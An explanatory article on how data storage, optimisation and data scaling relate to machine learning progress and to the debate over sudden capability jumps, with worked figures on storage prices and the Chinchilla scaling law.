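# Data storage, convex optimisation and the question of sudden jumps in machine learning

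## The drivers of machine learning and what counts as a sudden jump

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs improve at a task by working through examples, instead of following rules written by a programmer. It is used in modern speech recognition, machine translation, image search and chatbots. Two older technologies support it. Data storage, the disks, tapes and chips that hold information, has grown larger and cheaper for decades, and a program can learn only from examples that somebody has kept. Convex optimisation, the mathematics of finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, supplied many of the methods by which programs learn, and the software for such problems has become far faster. Most of this improvement came in steady increments. People who try to forecast artificial intelligence (AI) have long disputed whether such increments can produce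 an abrupt change in what machines can do, and the answer depends partly on what "abrupt" means.

### How a model learns

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015), a grant-maker's notes of interviews with three machine learning researchers, gives the example of a model that reads handwritten digits. A grey image of 64 by 64 pixels becomes a list of 4,096 numbers. A neural network multiplies that list by a table of parameters called weights, applies a simple non-linear function to the result, and repeats these steps through several layers until it produces ten numbers, one for the probability of each digit. The answers are useless until the network is trained on thousands of images with known correct labels. During training, a loss function measures the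 gap between output and label as a single number, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce that number.

The common optimiser is gradient descent, which repeats one rule:

new parameters = old parameters − η × (gradient of the loss)

The gradient is the list of slopes that shows how the loss changes with each parameter. The constant η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step.

A simple model has one parameter, w, and predicts y as w times x. The only training example is x = 2, y = 6, and w starts at 1. The prediction is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so a learning rate of 0.05 raises w by 0.8, to 1.8. The prediction rises to 3.6 and the error falls to 5.76. Each step removes 40% of the remaining distance to the correct value, w = 3, and this proportion is a simple example of a convergence rate.

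A graph of this error against w is a bowl with a single lowest point, so the problem is convex and small enough steps downhill always lead to the bottom. The loss of a neural network with millions or billions of parameters generally does not have this shape, so the same downhill rule is no longer guaranteed to reach the lowest point, although it works well in practice.

### Data, compute and algorithms

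Ben Buchanan's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020), written for CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, introduced the name "AI triad" for the three things that make such training possible: data, algorithms and computing power. The International AI Safety Report 2026 still attributes recent progress to more compute, better algorithms, and larger and better datasets, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

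Storage belongs mainly under data. Capacity limits how many examples an organisation can keep, but people still have to collect, clean and often label them, and most of what the world's disks hold never becomes training data. Storage also affects compute, because a fast processor sits idle while waiting for a slow disk. Amodei, who then worked on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu, gave Open Philanthropy a list of ways to lower error rates. It included faster storage and processing of data, more labelled recordings, and adding artificial noise to quiet recordings.

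Optimisation belongs under algorithms. An optimiser that reaches the same loss in half the steps halves the computing work, so an algorithmic gain can be expressed as an equivalent gain in hardware. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* does this for about a hundred computer vision models and estimates that better algorithms contributed as much as doubling the computing power every nine months. The estimate covers every sort of algorithmic improvement in image recognition, including new network designs, so it cannot show how much optimisers added. Solvers, the programs that find the best answer to a fully stated problem such as an airline's crew schedule, help machine learning directly only where somebody can write the learning task as such a problem.

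The three categories overlap. In a 2016 study of AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser pointed out that recent progress had come from combining particular algorithms with graphics chips built for other purposes, and asked how much of the credit should go to hardware and how much to software. Good algorithms can also make up for weak machines, and vice versa. Any percentage split among the three inputs therefore depends partly on how the person making it chooses to assign credit.

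### The view that steady trends drive the field

Muehlhauser made a qualified case for extrapolation in *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from AI. He noted that simply extending a trend is hard to beat as a forecasting method, citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock's large collection of political predictions. His neater example was computer chess. In 1989 David Levy asked participants at the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would defeat the human world champion. One participant named the right year, 1997. Thirteen named years between 1992 and 1995, twenty-eight named 1998 or later, and one answered "never". Ray Kurzweil, who just extended the existing trend, was almost exactly right.

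Muehlhauser doubted that the method would carry over to AI as a whole. Hardware had improved predictably for decades under Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power for a given price. But he thought software progress came "in fits and starts", and chess was the only possible exception he knew of. The examples in his footnotes support different conclusions. In linear programming, a form of convex optimisation, better algorithms had contributed more than faster processors over fifteen years. In a technique for checking proofs, a single breakthrough had raised efficiency by 20 orders of magnitude, a kind of jump that can occur even within an input that improves smoothly overall.

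Some practitioners hold a stronger view. The unnamed industry scientist in *Conversation with an AI Researcher* (2017) thought progress was limited almost entirely by hardware and data. The scientist believed that if the machines and datasets of 2017 had existed in the mid-1950s, the field would have reached roughly its 2017 state within ten to twenty years. As evidence, the scientist cited backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient in a many-layered network. Researchers had it decades before they had computers fast enough to make it useful.

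*Nature of progress in deep learning* makes the same point about AlexNet, the network behind a famous leap in image recognition in 2012. Its design and training method would have looked familiar to the computer scientist Yann LeCun in 1989, and much of the credit goes to the engineers who made faster chips and bigger hard drives, and to the people who gathered and labelled the images. Alexander Wissner-Gross emphasised data alone in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, suggesting that a lack of good datasets had held up many major breakthroughs. A more recent version of the argument, Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*, likewise describes progress as slow and steady.

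All of these are reconstructions after the event, and nobody can test them by rerunning the 1950s with modern chips. Another weakness they share is that if a result needs an algorithm, a dataset and a fast machine together, whichever arrives last will look like the cause. AlexNet is consistent with an account of steady hardware improvement, but it is equally consistent with one in which an input grows for twenty years with little effect and then produces a large gain all at once.

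### Measuring a jump

The most explicit measure of suddenness comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) defines a discontinuity as an advance that lifts some measure of progress substantially above the extrapolated trend. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that would have produced the same gain. In 2007, for instance, the ratings of chess programs rose by the equivalent of a little over five extra years of progress.

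AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the calculation:

size in years = (progress since the last data point ÷ past progress per year) − years elapsed

Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago, had been growing by two units a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a jump equal to a century of expected progress, coming after a century of standstill, counts as a discontinuity of zero years.

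Storage and computing grow by percentages, so for them the division uses logarithms. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year takes ln(k) ÷ ln(1 + g) years to multiply by k. *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) estimated how much information all the world's devices could handle in the years up to 2007. Kevin Kelly's blog, The Technium, gives the annual growth rates as 23% for storage, 28% for telecommunications and 58% for computing. A tenfold overnight jump in storage capacity would equal ln 10 ÷ ln 1.23, or 2.303 ÷ 0.207, which is about 11 years of progress.

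| Capacity | Yearly growth | An overnight tenfold gain equals | Overnight gain needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 23% | 11.1 years | about 8-fold |
| Telecommunications | 28% | 9.3 years | about 12-fold |
| Computing | 58% | 5.0 years | about 97-fold |

AI Impacts counts a discontinuity as "substantial" if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and "large" if it equals at least a hundred. The tenfold gain in storage only just qualifies as substantial, and if it took two years to arrive, it would be only 9.1 years ahead of the trend and would no longer qualify. At 23% annual growth, a large discontinuity would require capacity to multiply roughly a billion times at once. The same tenfold gain in computing falls well short of the ten-year threshold, because computing improves faster and a tenfold gain therefore equals fewer years of progress.

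What counts as a sudden jump depends partly on judgement, because someone must decide whether the past trend was a straight line or a curve, and in which year it began. The AI Impacts researchers assume a linear or exponential trend unless the data clearly rule both out, and they accept a new, faster trend only after two jumps in a row. They reserve the word "robust" for clear departures from a well-established trend. They also exclude a measure's first step from zero, because any such step, such as a new brand's first scooter, is an infinite improvement even if it reveals nothing about progress in transport. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) deliberately selected likely jumps, yet found only ten events that produced one that was both large and robust.

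If AI systems helped to build better AI systems, each round of progress might come a little faster than the last. AI Impacts do not strictly class such a feedback loop as a discontinuity, because no single step is far above the one before, but they grant that a fast enough loop would look much like one to people living through it.

### Inputs, capabilities and effects

Much of the disagreement about sudden progress comes from people measuring different things. Some look at the supply of data, chips and methods, others at what the trained systems can do, and others at the effects on jobs or the balance of power. Any one of these can jump without the others jumping.

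The board game Go went from "ten years away" to "done" within a couple of years, when the company DeepMind's program AlphaGo mastered it. The scientist in *Conversation with an AI Researcher* did not see this as a leap in capability, because a company had seen promising results and put far more engineers and hardware on the problem than anyone before it. One project's share of the world's computers had jumped, though the total stock had not, and observers were judging progress by the trend for university budgets. This is one insider's reading, but it suggests checking whether an apparent leap on a task coincided with a leap in spending on it.

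In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015), Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning, argued that a highly capable AI would presumably learn from experience and run much faster than a human brain. He concluded that its abilities "may change rapidly", which would rule out the usual process of trial and error. He did not discuss storage or convex optimisation. The sudden change in capabilities he described would come from how the system itself learns and runs, and would not require a jump in any input.

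A small improvement in performance can have a large effect if it crosses a threshold. AI Impacts gives the example of a slightly better boat, which may be the first that can reach the next island. In 2015, the best speech recognition systems got about 30% of words wrong in noisy surroundings and 6 to 7% in quiet ones, and Amodei thought that an error rate about four times lower might lead to much wider use. The notes from Open Philanthropy also record "strongly non-linear returns" in moving from 90% to 100% automation, presumably because a job that is 90% automated still needs a person present. Effects can also feed back into inputs. Muehlhauser cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that once an application becomes good enough to sell, small improvements are worth large sums, which draws in more investment.

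AI Impacts doubt that such thresholds often cause jumps in value for money. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres per second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and buyers would pay accordingly. Bullet speed might then jump while value for money barely changed. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since explosive power per kilogram jumped enormously but cost-effectiveness did not obviously do so. But the argument only works if manufacturers know where the threshold is and aim for it. It seems weaker for a general-purpose model, whose developers reduce an overall loss and may find out only afterwards which tasks the model has become good enough to do.

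### Warning time

AI Impacts describes two scenarios that arguably require a large discontinuity, one in which a single party gains a decisive strategic advantage and one in which a single deployment of AI matters above all others. The effort planners put into these scenarios should therefore depend on how likely such a discontinuity is. A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, says that continuous progress gives more warning of new capabilities and makes it easier to prepare safeguards and pass regulation. Steinhardt similarly worries that if AI automates many jobs within a short period, unemployment could spike before governments have a policy ready.

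Measuring a jump by the years of growth it skips is useful because it also shows how much preparation time is lost. Anyone who had planned for 23% annual growth in storage would lose about eleven years if storage rose tenfold overnight. Smooth growth can also leave little time to prepare. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, treats a slowdown, a continuation of current rates and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible before 2030. Even without a sudden jump, if computing power kept growing at 58% a year, a regulator who took five years to draft a rule on it would finish when there was about ten times as much.

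## How data storage has grown and what it made possible

World storage capacity grew by roughly a quarter each year between 1986 and 2007, because people bought more devices and engineers fitted more bits into each one. The engineering matters most for price, because a manufacturer who doubles the number of bits on the same disk can sell each bit for about half as much.

### How disks and flash hold bits

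A hard disk contains a stack of spinning platters, each with a thin magnetic coating. A head on a moving arm hovers just above the surface. It writes data by magnetising tiny patches in one of two directions, and reads data by detecting the magnetism of the patches passing beneath it. Areal density, the number of bits per square inch, grew by between 25% and 100% a year over the disk's first 57 years, according to the trade publication StorageNewsletter.

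Each patch consists of many magnetic grains, and engineers raised density mostly by making the grains and heads smaller. In the mid-2000s they also began to magnetise the grains upright instead of flat along the surface, so bits could be packed closer together. But ordinary warmth can flip a grain that is too small, which destroys the bit. A harder magnetic material keeps its direction better, but the head is too weak to write on it. Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) solves this problem by briefly heating the spot with a laser during writing.

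New storage methods take a long time to reach the market. Computer History Museum's *hdd areal density reaches 1 terabit sq in* lists a 2002 design for a disk with one terabit per square inch and a 2012 demonstration in which the manufacturer Seagate reached that density. Seagate used heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR). Its main rival, Western Digital, does not plan to ship HAMR drives in volume until the first half of 2027, according to 鲍's *西部数据电话会*, a Chinese report on the company's October 2026 earnings call.

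Flash memory, used in phones and solid-state drives (SSDs), has no moving parts. Each cell is a transistor with an insulated layer that traps electric charge, and the amount of charge changes the voltage at which the transistor switches on. A cell with 8 distinguishable levels of charge stores three bits, and one with 16 levels stores four. Storing the fourth bit raises capacity by a third but requires twice as many levels in the same voltage range, so the cell is slower and wears out sooner. Manufacturers also stack cells in many layers, which raises capacity without shrinking the cells.

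Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn, in *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components*, a presentation from IBM, set out how density turns into lower prices:

cost per bit = cost per unit of area ÷ bits per unit of area

If the cost per unit area stays constant and density grows by a fraction α each year, the cost per bit falls by 1 − 1/(1 + α). Under Moore's law, density doubles every two years, so α = 0.41 and the cost per bit falls by 29% a year. The IBM researchers found that flash density was growing by 33% a year and tape density by 25%, while disk density grew by only 14% a year over eight years and slowed further towards the end. If the cost per unit area stayed constant, the cost per bit would fall by 25% a year for flash, 20% for tape and 12% for disks. That assumption is weakest for flash, because every extra layer of cells adds manufacturing steps and raises the cost per unit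 area.

### World capacity since 1986

The 23% growth rate in Hilbert and López's 2011 inventory was based on their first estimates. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity* (Hilbert and López, 2012) slightly revised the 2007 total, to 309 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and put growth at about 25% a year. At that rate, an overnight tenfold jump would equal 10.3 years of progress instead of 11.1. *Information Quantity* (Hilbert, 2017) extended the series to 2014. The growth rates in this table are calculated from its totals.

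| Year | World storage capacity | Yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 2.6 exabytes | |
| 1993 | 16 exabytes | 30% |
| 2000 | 54 exabytes | 19% |
| 2007 | 309 exabytes | 28% |
| 2014 | 4,600 exabytes | 47% |

The apparent acceleration after 2007 may not be real, because the 2014 figure was compiled differently. For the years up to 2007, Hilbert and López counted 60 kinds of device, from vinyl records to mobile phones, using more than 1,100 sources. For 2014, Hilbert combined estimates, some of them from other research groups. All the totals also measure capacity as if every device were full, and they include duplicates, so a million copies of one film count a million times.

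Growth in digital storage matters more for machine learning than growth in total storage, because a learning program cannot use analogue data until somebody digitises it. Less than 1% of stored information was digital in 1986. The share was still only 25% in 2000, with most of the rest on media such as videocassettes, according to eWeek's *Global Data Storage Capacity Totals 295 Exabytes*. By 2007 it was 94%. Digital capacity therefore rose from at most 0.026 exabytes in 1986 to about 290 in 2007, or by at least 56% a year. That is more than twice the growth rate of total storage, and nearly the 58% a year at which general-purpose computing grew.

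For later years, the usual figures come from IDC, a market research firm. StorageNewsletter's *Total WW Storage Data at 6.8ZB in 2020, Up 17% From 2019* (2020) reports IDC's estimate of the world's installed storage in 2020 as 6.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes), up 17% on the year before. IDC's *Worldwide Enterprise Global StorageSphere by Vertical Industry Forecast, 2022-2026* gives 7.9 zettabytes for 2021. These figures can't be joined to Hilbert's in one curve, because he converts all data to the size it would have under the best compression available in 2014. IDC's figures suggest growth of 16 or 17% a year, well below the earlier pace.

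### Falling prices and the slowdown after 2010

*Costs of information storage* (AI Impacts, 2015) found that storage prices fell about tenfold every 4.6 years over the long run, or about 39% a year. The rate was the same for hard disks from 1985 to 2015 and for various kinds of storage over sixty years, during which the price fell by thirteen orders of magnitude. In 2015 cheap disk space cost about $0.03 per gigabyte. Data of this kind is biased towards low prices. For example, the compiler of the disk prices in Our World in Data's *Historical price of disk drives* (2024) generally recorded the lowest price he could find, so typical buyers paid more.

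Falling prices changed how people treated old data. The Register (2014) described the reasoning of David Rosenthal, who writes about long-term storage. While prices fell quickly, anyone who could afford to keep data for a few years could afford to keep it for good. Suppose a drive lasts five years and its owner then buys a replacement of the same size. If prices fall by 39% a year, each replacement costs about 8% of the one before, and the whole endless series of purchases costs only 1.09 times the first drive. If prices fall by 12% a year, the multiple is 2.1, and if they stop falling the bill grows without limit. (The calculation leaves out electricity and staff.)

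Cheap storage probably helped machine learning mainly by letting people keep files without deciding in advance whether they would be useful. Companies and archives could keep web pages, photographs and logs for which they had no particular plan, and researchers later trained models on some of them.

The fall in disk prices then slowed. AI Impacts found that prices had not dropped substantially between 2011 and 2015. Rosenthal's blog post *the medium term prospects for long term* (2016) dates the start of the slowdown to 2010, which suggests that the flooding in Thailand in late 2011 was not the only cause, although it shut factories that made a large share of the world's disks and disk parts. The post also points out that in 2014, two and a half years after the floods, disk storage cost more than seven times what the old trend implied. This is consistent with AI Impacts' finding, since if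 prices had been falling 39% a year and then stayed flat for four years, they would end up 7.4 times higher than the trend implied.

The slow growth in density measured at IBM explains the lasting change in prices better than a flood does. A flood can explain a spike, but prices should have returned towards the old trend once factories recovered, and they did not.

The disk industry expected growth to recover. AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014) reported an industry forecast that density would grow by 30% a year and disk capacity would rise tenfold in a decade. As of late 2026, Seagate's largest drives hold 44 terabytes. Growth from about 10 terabytes to 44 in twelve years is 13% a year, which is close to the rate at IBM's count and less than half the rate in the roadmap.

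### Shortage and rising prices in 2025 and 2026

Storage prices rose instead of falling between 2025 and late 2026, mainly because of demand from AI data centres. Shanklin (2026), in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*, reported in September that both SSDs and hard disks had doubled in price. A 2-terabyte portable SSD that had once sold for as little as $100 cost $216 in February, according to PetaPixel's *AI Has Made It Absurdly Expensive to Capture and Store Your Photos* (2026).

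Disk makers have little spare supply and do not plan to build many more drives. Seagate shipped 220 exabytes in the quarter to early October 2026, 90% of it to data centres, according to a report on its earnings call (鲍, 2026, *希捷电话会*). Customers have reserved most of its high-capacity output until 2028. Seagate intends to raise that output by about 25% a year by making drives denser, without making more of them. Western Digital has a similar policy, and its average price per terabyte rose by 28% in a year, according to 鲍. Its revenue rose by 55% over the same period, from $2.82 billion (Western Digital, 2025). Dividing 1.55 by 1.28 suggests that it shipped about 21% more capacity, so more than half of the revenue growth came from higher prices.

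Severe disk shortages pushed orders towards flash in late 2025, when the five largest flash makers had combined quarterly revenue of $21.2 billion, according to *AI Server Storage Demand Surges* (2026) by the market research firm TrendForce. TrendForce's *NAND Flash Wafer Supply Tightens Further* (2025) reported that some contract prices for flash wafers rose by more than 60% in November 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, the revenue of the five largest listed makers had reached $86.3 billion, according to IT之家's *TrendForce数据：五大上市NAND闪存制造商2026Q3相关营收环比增长25.2%* (2026). Factories cannot quadruple their output in nine months, so most of this increase must reflect higher prices.

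TrendForce attributes the latest growth mainly to running AI models rather than training them. A model answering users caches intermediate results for each conversation and often looks up documents in a database, and both tasks need fast flash. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that flash and DRAM together will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. This figure overstates the share for storage by an unknown amount, because it includes DRAM, which is working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.

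The flash market seemed to be turning by the end of 2026, after about 18 months of rising prices (Han, *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26*, 2026). TrendForce forecast that contract prices would still rise by 8 to 13% in the fourth quarter and then begin to fall in early 2027 (Evertiq, *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027*, 2026). Chinese cloud companies had cut their orders, partly because they could not get enough AI chips to go with the storage. TrendForce also expects the supply of flash, measured in bits, to grow by 25 to 30% in 2027.

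### The size and price of a training set

A large text training set might contain 15 trillion tokens. An English token is about four characters long, and each character usually takes one byte:

15,000,000,000,000 tokens × 4 bytes = 60,000,000,000,000 bytes = 60 terabytes

Two of Seagate's 44-terabyte drives would hold the 60-terabyte training set. The company's revenue of $4.23 billion, divided by the 220 exabytes it shipped, comes to about $19 per terabyte, so 60 terabytes of disk cost roughly $1,150 at the prices large customers pay. Flash costs about ten times as much. TechSpot's *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks* (2026) lists a price of $24.90 for a one-terabit product in November 2026. There are eight bits in a byte, so this is about $200 per terabyte, or $12,000 for the training set, not including the cost of turning the chips into finished drives.

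These sums are trivial beside the cost of the processors that train a large model, even after two years of rising prices. AI Impacts' disk series implies that a gigabyte cost about $95,000 in 1985, so the same 60 terabytes would have cost nearly $6 billion. By 2015 they cost $1,800. If the price had kept falling at the old rate until 2026, they would now cost about $7 instead of $1,150, but that difference would not change any decision about whether to train a language model.

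Other kinds of data take up far more space. The estimates in the table use Seagate's average price and plausible round figures for each kind of data.

| Material | Size | 44-terabyte drives | Cost of disk space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens of text | 60 terabytes | 2 | $1,150 |
| 100 saved states of a model with a trillion parameters, at 12 bytes per parameter | 1,200 terabytes | 28 | $23,000 |
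| A million hours of video at 5 megabits per second | 2,250 terabytes | 52 | $43,000 |
| A year of logs from 100 test cars, at 1 gigabyte per second, 8 hours a day, 250 days | 720,000 terabytes | about 16,400 | $14 million |

A checkpoint is a copy of a model partway through training, which engineers keep so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash. It contains the parameters and usually two further numbers per parameter that the optimiser needs to continue. At four bytes per number, a checkpoint of a model with a trillion parameters takes up 12 terabytes, so five checkpoints take up as much space as all the text. Sensor logs are the only item in the table for which storage might affect what an organisation decides to record. According to 鲍, Western Digital's chief executive told analysts that makers of self-driving systems in Asia were asking for more disks.

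### How fast the data can be read

A drive can be large enough for a dataset but too slow to deliver it. StorageNewsletter notes that disk speed has lagged behind computer speed. Part of the reason is geometric. Engineers raise areal density by packing more bits along each circular track and by fitting more tracks side by side. A head reads one track at a time, so only packing more bits along each track makes reading faster. Doubling both the bits per track and the number of tracks quadruples the drive's capacity but only doubles its reading speed, so reading the whole drive takes twice as long.

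A large disk can read perhaps 300 megabytes per second, so reading a full 44-terabyte drive takes about 41 hours. Training on text needs much less speed, since spreading 60 terabytes over a 60-day run requires under 12 megabytes per second. One ordinary disk can supply that if the examples are shuffled beforehand and stored in the order they will be read. Reading each example from a random place would be much slower, because the disk's arm would have to move each time.

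Checkpoints are harder to handle because writing 12 terabytes to one disk at the same speed would take 11 hours, and thousands of expensive processors might stand idle for some of that time. A thousand disks working in parallel would need about 40 seconds. Engineers therefore buy many drives, or faster flash, for speed, although a few disks could hold the data. Video raises a similar problem, since a model trained on it reads far more bytes than one trained on text.

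### From stored data to training data

People store only a small part of the information they produce. In 2007 the world could have stored 16% of what it communicated that year, up from less than 1% in 1986, according to Hilbert and López. IDC later forecast that the world would create or copy 175 zettabytes of data in 2025, but that manufacturers would need to ship only about 22 zettabytes of new capacity from 2018 to 2025. Seagate sponsored that forecast and had an interest in large numbers. Even so, the forecast implies that people discard nearly all data soon after creating it, for example because they stream a film instead of saving it.

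A training set of 60 terabytes would fill less than a hundred-millionth of the 7.9 zettabytes of storage that IDC counted in 2021. Much of the rest is empty space, duplicate copies, video and program files. Text takes up very little room. According to eWeek, all the world's paper, counting every copy of every book and newspaper, held 19.4 petabytes in 2007 (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes), or 0.007% of total storage.

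Developers also need the right to use the data, and the data has to be useful for training. Private messages and medical records are stored on drives whose owners will not give AI developers access, and copyright restricts the use of many books and films. Buying more disks does not remove these restrictions, or produce new text once developers have used most of the suitable text.

### Whether storage drives progress

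Progress in machine learning did not slow when disk prices stopped falling. Prices were almost flat from 2011 to 2015, and AlexNet's leap in image recognition came in 2012. This suggests that cheaper storage was not a continuing cause of progress, though the comparison is rough, since organisations kept buying drives and could still use everything they had saved before 2010. It fits the view that progress required enough storage for text and photographs, and that this need had largely been met by about 2010. Further savings on a storage bill of a thousand dollars make little difference to a laboratory that spends millions on computing.

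During the shortage of 2025 and 2026, the influence ran mainly from AI to storage, as AI raised storage prices. IDC's *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2025–2029* (2025) already described the growth of capacity as marked by "uncertainty and restraint". High prices matter most to organisations that record video or sensor data, and to small groups that pay retail prices and have no long-term contracts. They may delete recordings that a future method could have learned from.

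A steady fall in price can contribute to an abrupt result. Over three decades, the cost of storing 60 terabytes fell gradually from billions of dollars to a few thousand. Meanwhile, people accumulated data, much of it without any thought of training a model. Once researchers had algorithms and processors that could use this data, they did not have to spend decades collecting it.

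## How more data improves models, and why each addition helps less

Doubling a training set usually improves a model, but each doubling helps less than the one before. Opinion polls follow a simple version of this rule as their samples grow, and language and image models improve more slowly than polls do.

### Sampling error

Suppose a share p of a large population will vote yes, and a pollster asks n people chosen at random. The typical error of the poll, called the standard error, is

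standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If the true proportion is 50%, a poll of 100 people has a standard error of 5 percentage points, a poll of 400 has 2.5, and a poll of 10,000 has 0.5. The error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of people polled, so halving it takes four times as many people. Adding 300 people to the poll of 100 removes 2.5 points of error, but adding them to the poll of 10,000 removes less than a hundredth of a point.

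Experiments show that a language model's errors fall more slowly with more data than a poll's do. The model has to learn a vast number of patterns, many of them rare, whereas a poll estimates a single number.

### Early experiments with words and photographs

In 2001 most researchers in language processing still compared their methods on about a million words of text, although far more was available online. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, used a billion words. The two Microsoft researchers wanted a better grammar checker, and before designing cleverer algorithms they tested whether more text would improve existing ones. They trained four standard methods on larger and larger samples to choose the right word from a set that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". The training data needed no manual labelling, because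 any well-edited text already contains the right word. They then tested the methods on a million words from the Wall Street Journal.

Average accuracy over ten sets of words rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the amount of text, up to a billion words, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of percentage points. For "then" and "than", accuracy was 96.2% with a million words and 98.8% with a billion. The number of errors fell by a factor of 3.1, compared with 32 under the square-root rule. For "among" and "between", errors fell by a factor of only 1.9. Some of these errors might remain however much text was added, because the programs used only nearby words. Even so, Banko and Brill proposed that the field put more effort into building large training sets and less into comparing algorithms on small ones.

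*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, a 2009 paper by the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, made a broader case for more data. Google had released counts of word sequences from a trillion words of web text, a million times as much text as in the earlier Brown Corpus. The web text was full of spelling mistakes and fragments, but the researchers thought its size outweighed these faults. Simple models that memorised phrases from a huge collection did better than elaborate models trained on less data. The researchers warned against discarding rare events, because much web data is "individually rare but collectively frequent".

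They also thought that many tasks have a threshold of sufficient data. Their example was a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that removes an unwanted car from a photograph and fills the gap with a piece of another photograph. The results were poor with a collection of thousands of photographs, but the same algorithm worked well with millions. The article gives no results for collections of intermediate size, so the improvement may have been gradual.

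Rare patterns can explain why progress is slower than the square-root rule predicts. In a toy model, the kth most common pattern in a language occurs with a frequency proportional to 1 ÷ k^1.4, and a learner masters a pattern after seeing it a fixed number of times. After D examples, the learner has mastered a number of patterns proportional to D^(1/1.4), and the rest make up a share of the language proportional to D^(−0.4/1.4), or about D^(−0.29). Each addition helps less because most new text repeats patterns the learner already knows, and the patterns it has yet to master are increasingly rare. This is a power law, so multiplying the data by a given factor always cuts the remaining error by the same percentage.

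Images gave similar results. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, pointed out that the largest training set in common use had stayed at about a million images for five years while processors and models grew. The obstacle was a lack of images labelled and checked by people. Sun and colleagues used an internal Google collection of 300 million images with automatic labels, about 20% of them wrong. They trained networks on this collection, then adapted them to tasks such as finding objects in a picture.

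The score on a standard object-detection test rose from 34.3 to 36.7 when 300 million training images replaced the usual 1.2 million. That is a 250-fold increase, or about eight doublings, so each doubling added roughly 0.3 points. The comparison somewhat understates the value of data, because the larger set had worse labels and training stopped early, after two months on 50 graphics chips. In a separate test with random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million images, performance rose with the logarithm of the number of images. Larger networks gained more from the extra data. A network with 152 layers gained 3 points on the detection test, and one with 50 layers gained 1.87.

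A follow-up, *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), used nearly 3 billion images. The larger collection produced a better model than the old collection did, even before training on either had repeated an image, so the advantage did not come only from avoiding repetition.

### The scaling law for language models

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, measured the effect of data on language models much more precisely. The team at DeepMind trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula to the results:

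L(N, D) = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

- L is the loss in predicting the next token.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A and α describe the extra loss that comes from having too few parameters.
- B and β describe the extra loss that comes from having too little data. A larger β means that this loss falls faster as data grows.

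The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Doubling the data cuts the term B ÷ D^β by about 18%, since 2^(−0.28) is about 0.82. Halving the term takes about 12 times as much data. If a training set grew by 23% a year, Hilbert and López's first estimate of the growth rate of world storage, the term would shrink by about 6% a year, since 1.23^(−0.28) is about 0.94.

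These percentages apply only to a small part of the loss. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a total loss of about 1.92, of which the data term is 0.14. Doubling the data would lower the total by a little over 1%.

Hoffmann and colleagues compared β with a limit from optimisation theory. Their models saw most of the text only once, so D determines both the sample size and the number of training steps. For standard methods that learn from random samples, theory suggests that the data term can shrink no faster than 1 ÷ √D, so β would be at most 0.5. The fitted value is well below that, and they suggested that future work on training methods should try to raise it.

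The formula also shows how to divide a computing budget between model size and data. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model can be trained on fewer tokens. A 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times as much computing power to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that this follows from α and β being nearly equal, which keeps the best ratio of tokens to parameters almost constant, at about 20.

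DeepMind tested the advice to train smaller models on more data by training Chinchilla with about the same computing power as its earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters and was trained on more than four times as many tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Data does not account for the whole gain, because the models also differed in smaller ways, including the optimiser.

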